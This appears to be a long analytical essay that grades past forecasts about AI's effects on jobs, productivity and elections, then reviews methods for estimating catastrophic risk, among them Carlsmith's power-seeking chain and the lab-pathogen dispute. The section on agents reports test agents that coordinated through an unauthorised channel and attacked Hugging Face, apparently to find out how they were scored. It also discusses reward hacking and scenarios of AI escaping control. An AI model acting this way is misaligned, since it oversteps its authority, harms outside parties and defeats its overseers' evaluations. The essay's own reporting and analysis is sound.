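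The 19% is a gap between two groups, not the share of jobs that disappeared. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the other. That left employment in the exposed group about 19% below where it would have been had it grown like the other group (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The gap was 15% in July 2025. If it keeps widening by four percentage points every eleven months, it will be about 36% in May 2030, which is large but well short of half.

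Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes David Deming of Harvard, who points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared and suspects remote work is the cause. Researchers at the New York Fed also found that companies are less willing to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment. This may be because remote work makes junior staff more expensive to train, an explanation that *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) takes from other recent work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

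Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer Deming. They say that by November 2022 exposed young workers had only returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later fall was new. The gap also remains when they control for remote work and interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. In 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*, the economist Jed Kolko calls the research on this question "collectively inconclusive", which still seems fair.

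### Productivity

A clear test of forecasts about AI and work is a trial that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, most an hour or two long. METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools on each task. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%. Economists expected a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts expected 38%.

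In one trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it, whereas economists had expected them to take 39% less time. Even after the trial, the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but in February 2026 it called the results unreliable because more developers were refusing to take part rather than work without AI (METR, 2026). AI probably helps these developers most, so their absence makes the measured benefit too small. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates from the data that AI made participants 6% faster overall, and 12% faster on tasks where they had expected it to help substantially. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence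 of how much more.

People's own estimates are far higher. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent thought that AI had made them three times as fast. Respondents also thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's trial was recording a slowdown, and by 2 in March 2026. Value is different from speed, and the respondents were not the trial's sixteen developers. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, which suggests that the others were exaggerating.

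A real gain in coding speed can also produce a smaller gain in a company's output, because writing code is only part of producing software. Dubach puts it at 25–35% of the work. If it is 30% and AI halves the time spent writing code, the whole job takes 15% less time.

The forecasts made in early 2025 were wrong for the tools they covered, but the direction of the effect they predicted may have been right for tools released within a year.

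### Elections and misuse

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. In November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay can't have prevented much, because two computer scientists had published their own copy in August.

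OpenAI had said only that people might misuse GPT-2, so nine months with little sign of misuse are weak evidence that the warning was wrong. The warning also looks more justified for later models. By May 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had counted more than 1,200 sites that published AI-generated news with little human oversight.

Fears about the 2024 elections were more specific. That January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The same month, a political consultant arranged for thousands of New Hampshire voters to receive a call in which a fake Biden voice told them not to vote in the primary.

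Little of the harm that people feared AI would do to the 2024 elections seems to have happened. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from that year's elections. Half were not meant to deceive, and they thought people could have made the rest cheaply without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 27 pieces of AI-generated content that spread widely during that summer's British, French and European elections, but no evidence that they had changed a result. The researchers could only count content that somebody had noticed, and a small effect on voters would be almost impossible to detect. Their findings are therefore stronger evidence that fakes did not overwhelm the elections than that fakes had no influence.

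Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher with a good record, made the same mistake in his 2021 year-by-year account of how AI might develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the account as almost entirely right but lists a rise in AI-generated propaganda among the exceptions. According to Second Thoughts, one of the people who wrote his next scenario has acknowledged that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

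Forecasters who thought mainly about elections correctly predicted that people would misuse deepfakes, but they were wrong about who would suffer most. As early as 2019, the company Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were pornographic, and almost all of those showed women who had not consented.

### Agents that exceed their authority

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro warned that even a chess-playing robot would try to break into other machines, copy itself and gather resources unless people designed it very carefully. He reasoned that almost any goal is easier to reach with more computers. In 2016 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Dario Amodei and others, described a more modest problem called reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Neither warning gave a date or a probability.

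In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was being scored.

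That closely fits the warning about reward hacking. It fits Omohundro's warning only partly. The agents did break into other machines to help with their task, but the task itself was about hacking, so this is less surprising than it would be from a chess robot. The harm was also far short of a catastrophe. The attack is good evidence that the behaviour in these warnings can occur outside a thought experiment, but we can't tell from one attack how often it occurs.

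Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected that by late 2025, AI in public use would no longer misbehave as badly as it had in 2023 and 2024, when, for example, a Google chatbot told a user to die. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They consider this only a possible counterexample, because users had partly provoked it. The forecast doesn't cover the Hugging Face attack, which happened in a test. Their scenario also has a company's safety team conclude in January 2027 that its model might be able to hack into servers and survive there if it escaped. Real agents attacked an outside company about six months before that date, though not in order to survive.

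### The grading of "AI 2027"

Both of those forecasts come from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It describes how AI companies might automate programming, then AI research, and reach AI far beyond human ability by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone. The authors later graded the early part in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). These are some of the results:

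| Subject | Scenario | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annual revenue rate of the leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The figure depends on how they average the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had grown mostly as expected. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they gave each subject equal weight instead because they consider computing power less informative. This choice is reassuring because they were grading their own predictions and it gave a lower figure. They also admit that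 some of their correct descriptions of AI models were already true when they published them.

In August the AI Futures Project (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%. Some of the increase may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench forecast that had gone badly. The group's largest remaining error was about public attention, which had not grown at all on the survey they chose to measure it. They also expected China's government to have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened.

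The project now uses the productivity estimates to predict when AI could replace a leading company's programmers. In its simplest model, the factor by which AI speeds up programming, minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present factor of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a factor of 20 when AI can replace the programmers. The factor minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. METR's second trial gave figures as low as 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound. Growing from 0.04 to 19 would take almost nine doublings, or nearly four years. Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today can therefore move the forecast by about two years.

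The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In November it titled an update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says that "past predictive failures are not what is important" and that what matters is what happens next. He is right that an earlier mistake doesn't remove a danger. But the case for 2027 relies on extending trends, so the forecasters' record of doing that should affect how much confidence we have in their dates. The good grades for 2025 and 2026 also only weakly support the dramatic part of the scenario, which describes a kind of progress that nobody has yet observed.

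### Do capabilities come early and effects late?

There is a saying that AI's capabilities arrive early and its social effects arrive late. Radiology and the 2024 elections fit the second half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a result that fits the first half, which is that participants in a large 2022 tournament underestimated AI's progress on several tests. But the same participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not generally too cautious about technology.

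In a survey about 2025 that the AI Futures Project cites, forecasters overestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve but underestimated one of its economic effects. They expected AI to reach 88% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and it reached 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

Enthusiasts have often expected new abilities too soon. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several examples, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which the post marks as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, and no OpenAI model solved one in 2025. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's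 model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems. If the proof holds up, the forecast named the wrong company and missed the date by less than a year.

Whether forecasts overestimate or underestimate AI progress depends partly on who is forecasting. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher test scores than people who expected it later. The same results could therefore fall short of the forecasts from a sample of enthusiasts but exceed those from a sample of sceptics.

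Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts also include a political effect and an AI ability that came earlier than he expected. He expected the United States to restrict exports of computer chips to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years before he predicted.

The effects that came early seem to have needed less cooperation. A government can restrict exports on its own authority, and a customer can subscribe to an AI service in minutes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need anyone outside OpenAI to adopt them. Replacing radiologists, by contrast, would have required changes to hospitals, insurance rules and the law. This explanation was made after the fact and rests on only a few cases. If it is right, the slow spread of AI through workplaces is a poor guide to how soon AI could cause harms that don't depend on wide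 adoption.

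## How is the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe calculated?

Readers can't check a probability of human extinction by waiting, as they could with Hinton's forecast about radiologists, so they have to judge it largely by the method used to produce it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 hazards and discussed ten kinds of method. About 45% of the sources, including every one about AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to data or a model. The other methods calculate a probability from past events or from a series of steps that could lead to catastrophe.

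The most severe catastrophes have never happened, so past events alone can't give their probability, according to the summary in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed methods for estimating it and found that each did poorly on at least one of four criteria: rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness for decisions. Seth Baum of the institute argued in reply that the more rigorous methods are harder to use. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this but thought that researchers could easily improve both rigour and ease of use.

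### When nothing has happened yet

The simplest calculation uses only the number of years without a disaster. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out that if an event has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens in the next trial is (s + 1) / (n + 2). There has been no nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945, so Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1) / (81 + 2) = 1/83, or about 1.2% a year.

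The rule of three gives an upper limit on the yearly risk of an event that hasn't happened in n years. If the risk is p a year, the chance of n years without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 3/n is the upper limit at 95% confidence. For nuclear war, after 81 years without one, the limit is 3/81, or about 3.7% a year.

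Both rules assume that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. Neither assumption fits nuclear war well. In 1946 only one country had nuclear weapons, and the risk in October 1962 was plainly higher than in an average month.

Laplace's rule also assumes that, before any evidence, every probability between 0% and 100% is equally plausible. For a new technology, it gives a 50% chance of disaster in the first year and, if that year is quiet, 33% in the second. These numbers come from the starting assumption and would be the same for any technology. They also depend on the unit of time. After one quiet year, counting in days instead of years gives a 50% chance of disaster in the next year, not 33%. With 81 years of data, the choice of unit no longer matters, and counting in months still gives 1.2% a year.

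The choice of what to count matters more. If the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki counts as a nuclear war, there has been one in 82 years, and Laplace's rule gives 2/84, or 2.4%. This is double the estimate when the bombing isn't counted, although the evidence is the same.

A constant risk of 1.2% a year would mean a 70% chance of nuclear war within a century. But under Laplace's rule, each year without a nuclear war lowers the estimate for the following year, so the chance over a century is 1 − 82/182, or 55%. Neither figure is a probability of global catastrophe, because a nuclear war could end after a few explosions. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate of how likely a nuclear war is to kill a large share of humanity, and no war provides data on this.

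Beard and colleagues describe the catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo's argument that analysts should count near misses because a short record will often contain no examples of a rare event. For example, if the chance of an asteroid of a given size hitting the Earth is 0.4% a year, there is a 67% chance that a century of records contains no impact. Records of asteroids that narrowly missed would help to correct an estimate based on impacts alone. This works well for asteroids because astronomers can measure how close each one came. It is harder to do for nuclear crises, because historians have to judge how close a government came to ordering a strike.

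### Humanity's survival so far

Humans have survived natural hazards for much longer than 81 years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this to put an upper bound on the risk from all natural causes together, including undiscovered ones. If the extinction rate μ is constant, the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). They set t at 200,000 years, a cautious figure for the age of *Homo sapiens*.

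If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting this long, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat a rate that high as almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 0.1% a century, the chance would have been 10%, so they regard this rate as a weaker upper limit. Counting the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, lowers the weaker limit tenfold, to 1 in 870,000 a year.

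These figures are upper limits, so the true risk could be far lower. The method is closely related to the rule of three, which gives 3/200,000, or 1 in 67,000, for 200,000 years.

Only survivors can do this calculation, a difficulty that also arises in scoring old warnings of extinction. To see how much this biases the result, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how long a species takes to develop science. If human-like species usually died out within a thousand years or so but had a small chance of developing science at any time, the few that succeeded would mostly have done so early and would have a short history. So a history of 200,000 years would still be good evidence of a low extinction rate. In this model, the bias raises the upper limits by less than a factor of two.

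The difficulty is serious only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, so that no species could look back and find that its own history was short. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Their limits also fit the fossil record of other species, such as *Homo erectus*, which lasted over 1.7 million years. The extinction of those species would not have prevented anyone from doing the calculation.

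The limits cover only risks that have stayed the same or fallen since prehistoric times. Humans have lived with volcanoes for 200,000 years but with nuclear weapons for only 81, which is about 2,500 times less evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis to show how easily a new risk could exceed the limit. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the lower of those odds gives a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction for that year, more than four times the highest limit for all natural causes.

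The limits can still be useful for a natural risk that modern life has made worse. A claim that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year implies that air travel, large cities and other modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, and biologists can debate whether they have.

#### The doomsday argument

A more ambitious argument uses humanity's age to estimate how much longer it will last. The astrophysicist Richard Gott assumed that people alive today are at a random point in humanity's total lifespan, which gives them a 2.5% chance of being in the last 2.5% of it. If they are, and humanity is 200,000 years old, it has at most about 5,100 years left. Gott therefore gave humanity a 97.5% chance of lasting longer than that.

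The result of a doomsday argument depends heavily on what counts as a random position. Reasoning about the number of humans ever born gives much gloomier results than reasoning about years, because so many births are recent. Beard and colleagues cite one version that gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century. They rate these arguments very low on everything except ease of use, but think they might help someone choose a starting probability before looking at evidence.

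### From small disasters to large ones

If small disasters of some kind are common enough to count, researchers can try to estimate from them how often large ones happen. They usually assume a power law, in which the frequency of events of at least size D is proportional to D^(−b). A larger b means that events become rarer more quickly as they get bigger.

For example, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list estimates of one impact every 500,000 years for asteroids at least 1 km across and one every six million years for those at least 5 km across. Impacts are 12 times rarer at five times the width, so b is about 1.5. Extending the curve to 10 km gives one impact roughly every 17 million years.

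The extended curve probably overestimates how often such large impacts happen. An asteroid of about 10 km killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and geologists know of no impact as large since. If the curve were right, there would be only about a 2% chance of such a long gap. The two estimates behind the curve come from different studies, and a curve through two points can be very inaccurate just beyond them.

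Asteroids are still the best case for this method, because astronomers don't have to rely on the curve. They have found nearly all the asteroids wider than 1 km that come near the Earth, and they expect none of them to hit it in the next century. No one can observe future wars or laboratory accidents in this way.

Even a reliable estimate of how often asteroids hit Earth doesn't give the rate of extinction, because people may survive an impact. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt that a 1 km asteroid would be likely to wipe out humanity. They cite an estimate that an impact large enough to significantly disrupt photosynthesis happens about once every 15 million years, but some people would probably survive even that.

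For disasters that people cause or spread, the curve used to model death tolls can determine the estimated probability of a catastrophe. According to Beard and colleagues, one group assumed a power law for deaths from biological attacks, while another researcher assumed an exponential distribution for deaths from influenza pandemics. If one outbreak in ten kills over a million people and one in a hundred kills over ten million, a power law through those two points gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that an outbreak kills over a billion. An exponential curve through the same points gives a chance of less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Both curves fit the data, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about outbreaks nobody has seen.

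Experts disagree about natural hazards too. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two published estimates of how often volcanic eruptions eject at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. One is every 1.1 million years and the other is every 17,000 years, a 65-fold difference. Beard and colleagues quote the geophysicist Jeffrey Love, who described the probability of an extreme solar storm as "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

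Some researchers adapt detailed computer models of the climate or pandemics instead of fitting a curve. Beard and colleagues rate this method highly for everything except ease of use. But scientists rarely build these models to study catastrophes. When a climate model occasionally produces an extreme result, they may disagree about whether the result is a warning or a fault in the model.

### Chains of conditional probabilities

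An event with no precedent may still be the end of a series of more familiar steps. The probability of the whole series is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Engineers have used fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures combine to cause a larger one, for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle. If a failure requires two things to go wrong, with probabilities p and q, its probability is pq. If either is enough, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Both formulas assume that the two things go wrong independently. Two cooling pumps that each fail on one day in a thousand would both fail on one day in a million if their failures were independent, but if they share a power supply, one power cut can stop both.

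#### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain for AI comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he estimated the probability that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070. In simplified wording, his steps were:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that plan and pursue goals | 65% | 65% |
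| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look useful | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the power-seeking systems do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

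One advantage of the chain over a single number is that a critic can accept five of the steps, change the probability of the other and calculate the effect. For example, somebody who gives the third step a 10% chance instead of 40% gets 1.3% for the whole chain.

The weakness of multiplying the steps' probabilities is that small errors in the same direction compound. Lowering every step by ten percentage points reduces the total to 1.6%, while raising every step by ten points, capped at 100%, increases it to 12.7%. Few people could defend choosing 65% over 75% for any of these steps, but the high total is about eight times the low one. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022, and adding about seven points to each step would be enough to produce that change.

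Some critics think long chains of steps systematically understate risk. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, and the product of even fairly confident estimates shrinks quickly as steps are added. Six steps at 90% give 53%, while six at 70% give 12%.

People also tend to forget that each step is conditional on the earlier ones. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each stage, Trump's chance was about 2%, but he won. His win alone doesn't prove that the estimate was bad, but 50% was clearly too low for the later stages, because a candidate who has survived the first four has shown that he is much stronger than he seemed at the start.

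Carlsmith stated his probabilities conditionally, which reduces this problem if he also managed to think about them that way. The chain's estimate can also be too low because it covers only one route to disaster. A person could use AI to cause a catastrophe without any system seeking power, and the probability of that would have to be added separately.

Chains can also overstate risk. Leaving out a step in effect gives it a probability of 100%. People also tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although each extra detail can only make it less likely. So the number of steps alone doesn't show whether the final estimate is too high or too low.

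#### Bates and the skewed distribution

In a 2022 essay on Carlsmith's model, Alex Bates criticised the use of a single number for each step. He took many people's estimates of the steps, then repeatedly picked one at random for each step and multiplied them together. Most of the results were well below the mean risk, because one low estimate makes the whole product small.

A simpler example shows why. Suppose a catastrophe needs four steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, so the average risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But the risk is below 1% in 11 of the 16 possible combinations, and the one combination where all four probabilities are 90% has a risk of 66% and accounts for about two-thirds of the average.

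Decisions about how much to spend on prevention should use the mean to calculate expected value, even though Bates is right that it describes the typical case poorly. This is because someone who can't tell which of the 16 combinations is real faces a 6.25% chance of catastrophe, which is the mean. The skew mostly affects the value of research, because finding out that one step has a probability of 10% would rule out the worst combination.

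Combining the probabilities at random also assumes that the uncertainties about each step are unrelated. If controlling AI turns out to be harder than expected, several of Carlsmith's steps become more likely at once. In the four-step example, if the probabilities were equally likely to be all 90% or all 10%, the average risk would be 33% instead of 6.25%. Whether the uncertainties are linked therefore matters more here than whether a person reports the mean or the median.

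### The dispute over influenza research

Two chains can diverge widely even when both start from the same accident data, as happened in a dispute about laboratory viruses. Research teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as substitutes for people. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments for 60 days, and that the pause lasted a year. In 2014 the United States stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous.

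The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby supported this decision. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, made an illustrative calculation with two steps:

1. Records of American laboratories working with dangerous agents showed four infections in high-containment laboratories in 2,044 laboratory-years. This is a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
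2. Published models suggested a 5–60% chance that one infected worker would start an outbreak that spread around the world.

Multiplying these gives a 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work. They then estimated that a pandemic would infect 24–38% of the world's population and kill 1–60% of those infected. The expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (Their article gives the smallest pandemic as 2 million deaths, but their inputs imply about 17 million, and the expected toll of 2,000 also requires roughly that number.)

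Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged that these numbers might overstate the risk, because the best laboratories might be safer than average and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, so the true infection rate in high-containment laboratories was probably higher than 0.2%.

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied in January 2015 that historical averages ignored the precautions in his own laboratory. He started from the same records and reduced the risk in eight ways:

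| Change | Fouchier's reason | Risk divided by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count only infections with viruses | None of the four infections involved a virus, so he used "less than one" | 4 |
| Count people instead of laboratories | His laboratory had 10 people with access, against an average of 34 | 3.4 |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | He assumed a factor of at least 10 | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | About 65% effective in healthy adults | 2.9 |
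| Antiviral drugs after an accident | About 80% effective | 5 |
| Infected staff release less virus | He assumed a hundredfold reduction after vaccination and treatment | 100 |
| Quarantine | At most one contact instead of about 100 | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets | He assumed that it spreads half as well | 2 |

The first five changes reduce the chance of an infection by a factor of about 2,000, and the last three reduce the chance that it spreads by a factor of 20,000. Together they reduce the risk by a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker far less than once in 33 billion years, and called the risk "negligible". Beard and colleagues cite this gap of more than seven orders of magnitude as an example of how a clear formula does little to guarantee objectivity.

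Together, the two factors of 100 and the factor of 10 for containment cut the estimated risk by a factor of 100,000, though none of the eight changes is very large and each precaution may sound reasonable on its own. Removing only the two factors of 100 would reduce Fouchier's 33 billion years to 3.3 million.

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) objected to nearly every change Fouchier had made to their estimate. Finding no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years doesn't show that the rate is below 1 in 2,044, because the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/2,044, or 0.15%, which is close to their original 0.2%. They called the factor of 10 for containment arbitrary. They also argued that Fouchier had counted some precautions twice, because many of the workers in the accident records had already been vaccinated or treated.

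They had better evidence against the first factor of 100. Clinical studies suggested that antiviral drugs cut a patient's infectiousness by a factor of about five, and their best guess for vaccines was a further factor of 1.7, for a combined factor of about eight. Even that reduction requires the drugs to work against the altered virus and somebody to notice the infection in time.

The most serious objection is that several precautions can fail together. A worker who doesn't know she is infected won't go into quarantine. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, staff sent out dangerous material that they believed was harmless, or material that they didn't know contained a dangerous virus. Vaccinating staff at the original laboratory doesn't protect the people who receive such material.

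If Fouchier's precautions work perfectly in 99% of infections but 1% go unnoticed or happen somewhere else, the chance that an infection spreads is at least 1% of 5–60%, or 0.05–0.6%. This is 200 times higher than Fouchier's estimate, even though the example assumes his precautions almost never fail. Adding more precautions of the same kind would hardly reduce that chance. A risk of once in 33 billion years is also much smaller than the chance that the calculation contains a mistake.

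Fouchier made some good arguments. He argued that a laboratory with airtight cabinets should be safer than an average one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a proper assessment should account for this. He also questioned the 60% death rate at the top of their range, because doctors may not have recorded mild cases of bird flu. They replied that there was little evidence of many missed mild cases, but didn't consider the question settled.

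His claim that the virus was poorly suited to humans was harder to reconcile with his earlier description of it as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that the experiments were supposed to help identify viruses that could cause a human pandemic. If ferret experiments are a poor guide to what happens in people, the research is somewhat less dangerous but also much less useful.

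Both sides had an interest in the result, since Fouchier did this research and Lipsitch and Inglesby were campaigning for limits on it. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, multiplied a 0.03% chance of an infection reaching the community by a 10% chance that it would then cause a pandemic, for an overall probability of 0.003%. This is about a third of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure and far higher than Fouchier's.

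The US government also paid an independent firm to assess the research. The firm could estimate only how much riskier some experiments were than others, because nobody had collected the data on laboratory accidents that it needed for an absolute probability. Its staff thought fairly simple studies could supply much of that data.

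## What probabilities do expert surveys and forecasting tournaments give?

Many possible catastrophes have no accident records to study, so researchers ask people to estimate their probability. The answers vary widely. In a 2023 project, a group of people worried about AI gave it a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while a group of sceptics gave it 0.12%. Some of the variation in published figures comes from how researchers choose participants, word questions and combine answers.

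### The Delphi method

Structured elicitation means collecting expert judgements by a fixed procedure instead of an ordinary discussion. The best-known early version is the Delphi method, which began at RAND in the late 1940s. A director sends a questionnaire to a panel of experts, who answer anonymously so that nobody can dominate by being famous or loud. The director sends everyone a statistical summary of the answers and invites them to revise their own. The answers usually converge after a few rounds. The 1964 RAND study whose forecasts did badly in Mullins's sample used this method.

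Harold Sackman, who also worked at RAND, looked at about 150 Delphi studies and thought the agreement they produced was mostly an illusion. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), he called it "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Suppose nine experts expect a device by 2000 and a tenth expects it by 2040. If the tenth changes her answer to 2010 after seeing a summary of the others' answers, the panel agrees more, but nobody has learned anything about the device.

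He also complained that directors had no consistent rule for who counted as an expert, that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laymen's, that the questions were often vague, and that panellists made snap judgements about complicated issues. He recommended that companies and governments drop the method until experiments had shown that it worked, though he allowed that it might be useful as an informal exercise. He admitted that he had not proved most Delphi results wrong, and he didn't compare the method with its rivals, so his critique supports testing Delphi more than it supports replacing it with any particular alternative.

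### Combining the answers

The choice of average can greatly change a group's estimate. Suppose five people put a risk at 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 60%. The median (the middle answer) is 10%, but the mean is 18.2%. If the most worried person moves from 60% to 90%, the mean rises to 24.2% and the median stays at 10%. If the least worried person instead lowers their estimate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, the mean falls only to 18.0% and the median again stays at 10%.

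Someone who considers each of the five equally likely to be right should use the mean, as with the uncertain steps in a chain. The median better describes typical opinion and is less sensitive to a few careless answers. Neither average shows how low the sceptics' estimates are.

A forecast date from a survey, such as "a 50% chance by 2042", depends partly on the analyst's choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents to one large survey give only a few pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement.

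### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that was meant to avoid the snap judgements Sackman complained of. It had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other risks. (A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered its questions about AI, so there can't have been only 80.)

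The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams drawn from their own group, then joined teams that mixed experts with superforecasters, and finally considered the reasoning of another team. They wrote out their reasons, and the organisers paid prizes for good ones. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. These were the median probabilities for 2100:

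| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The expert figures for AI come from only about 30 AI specialists.

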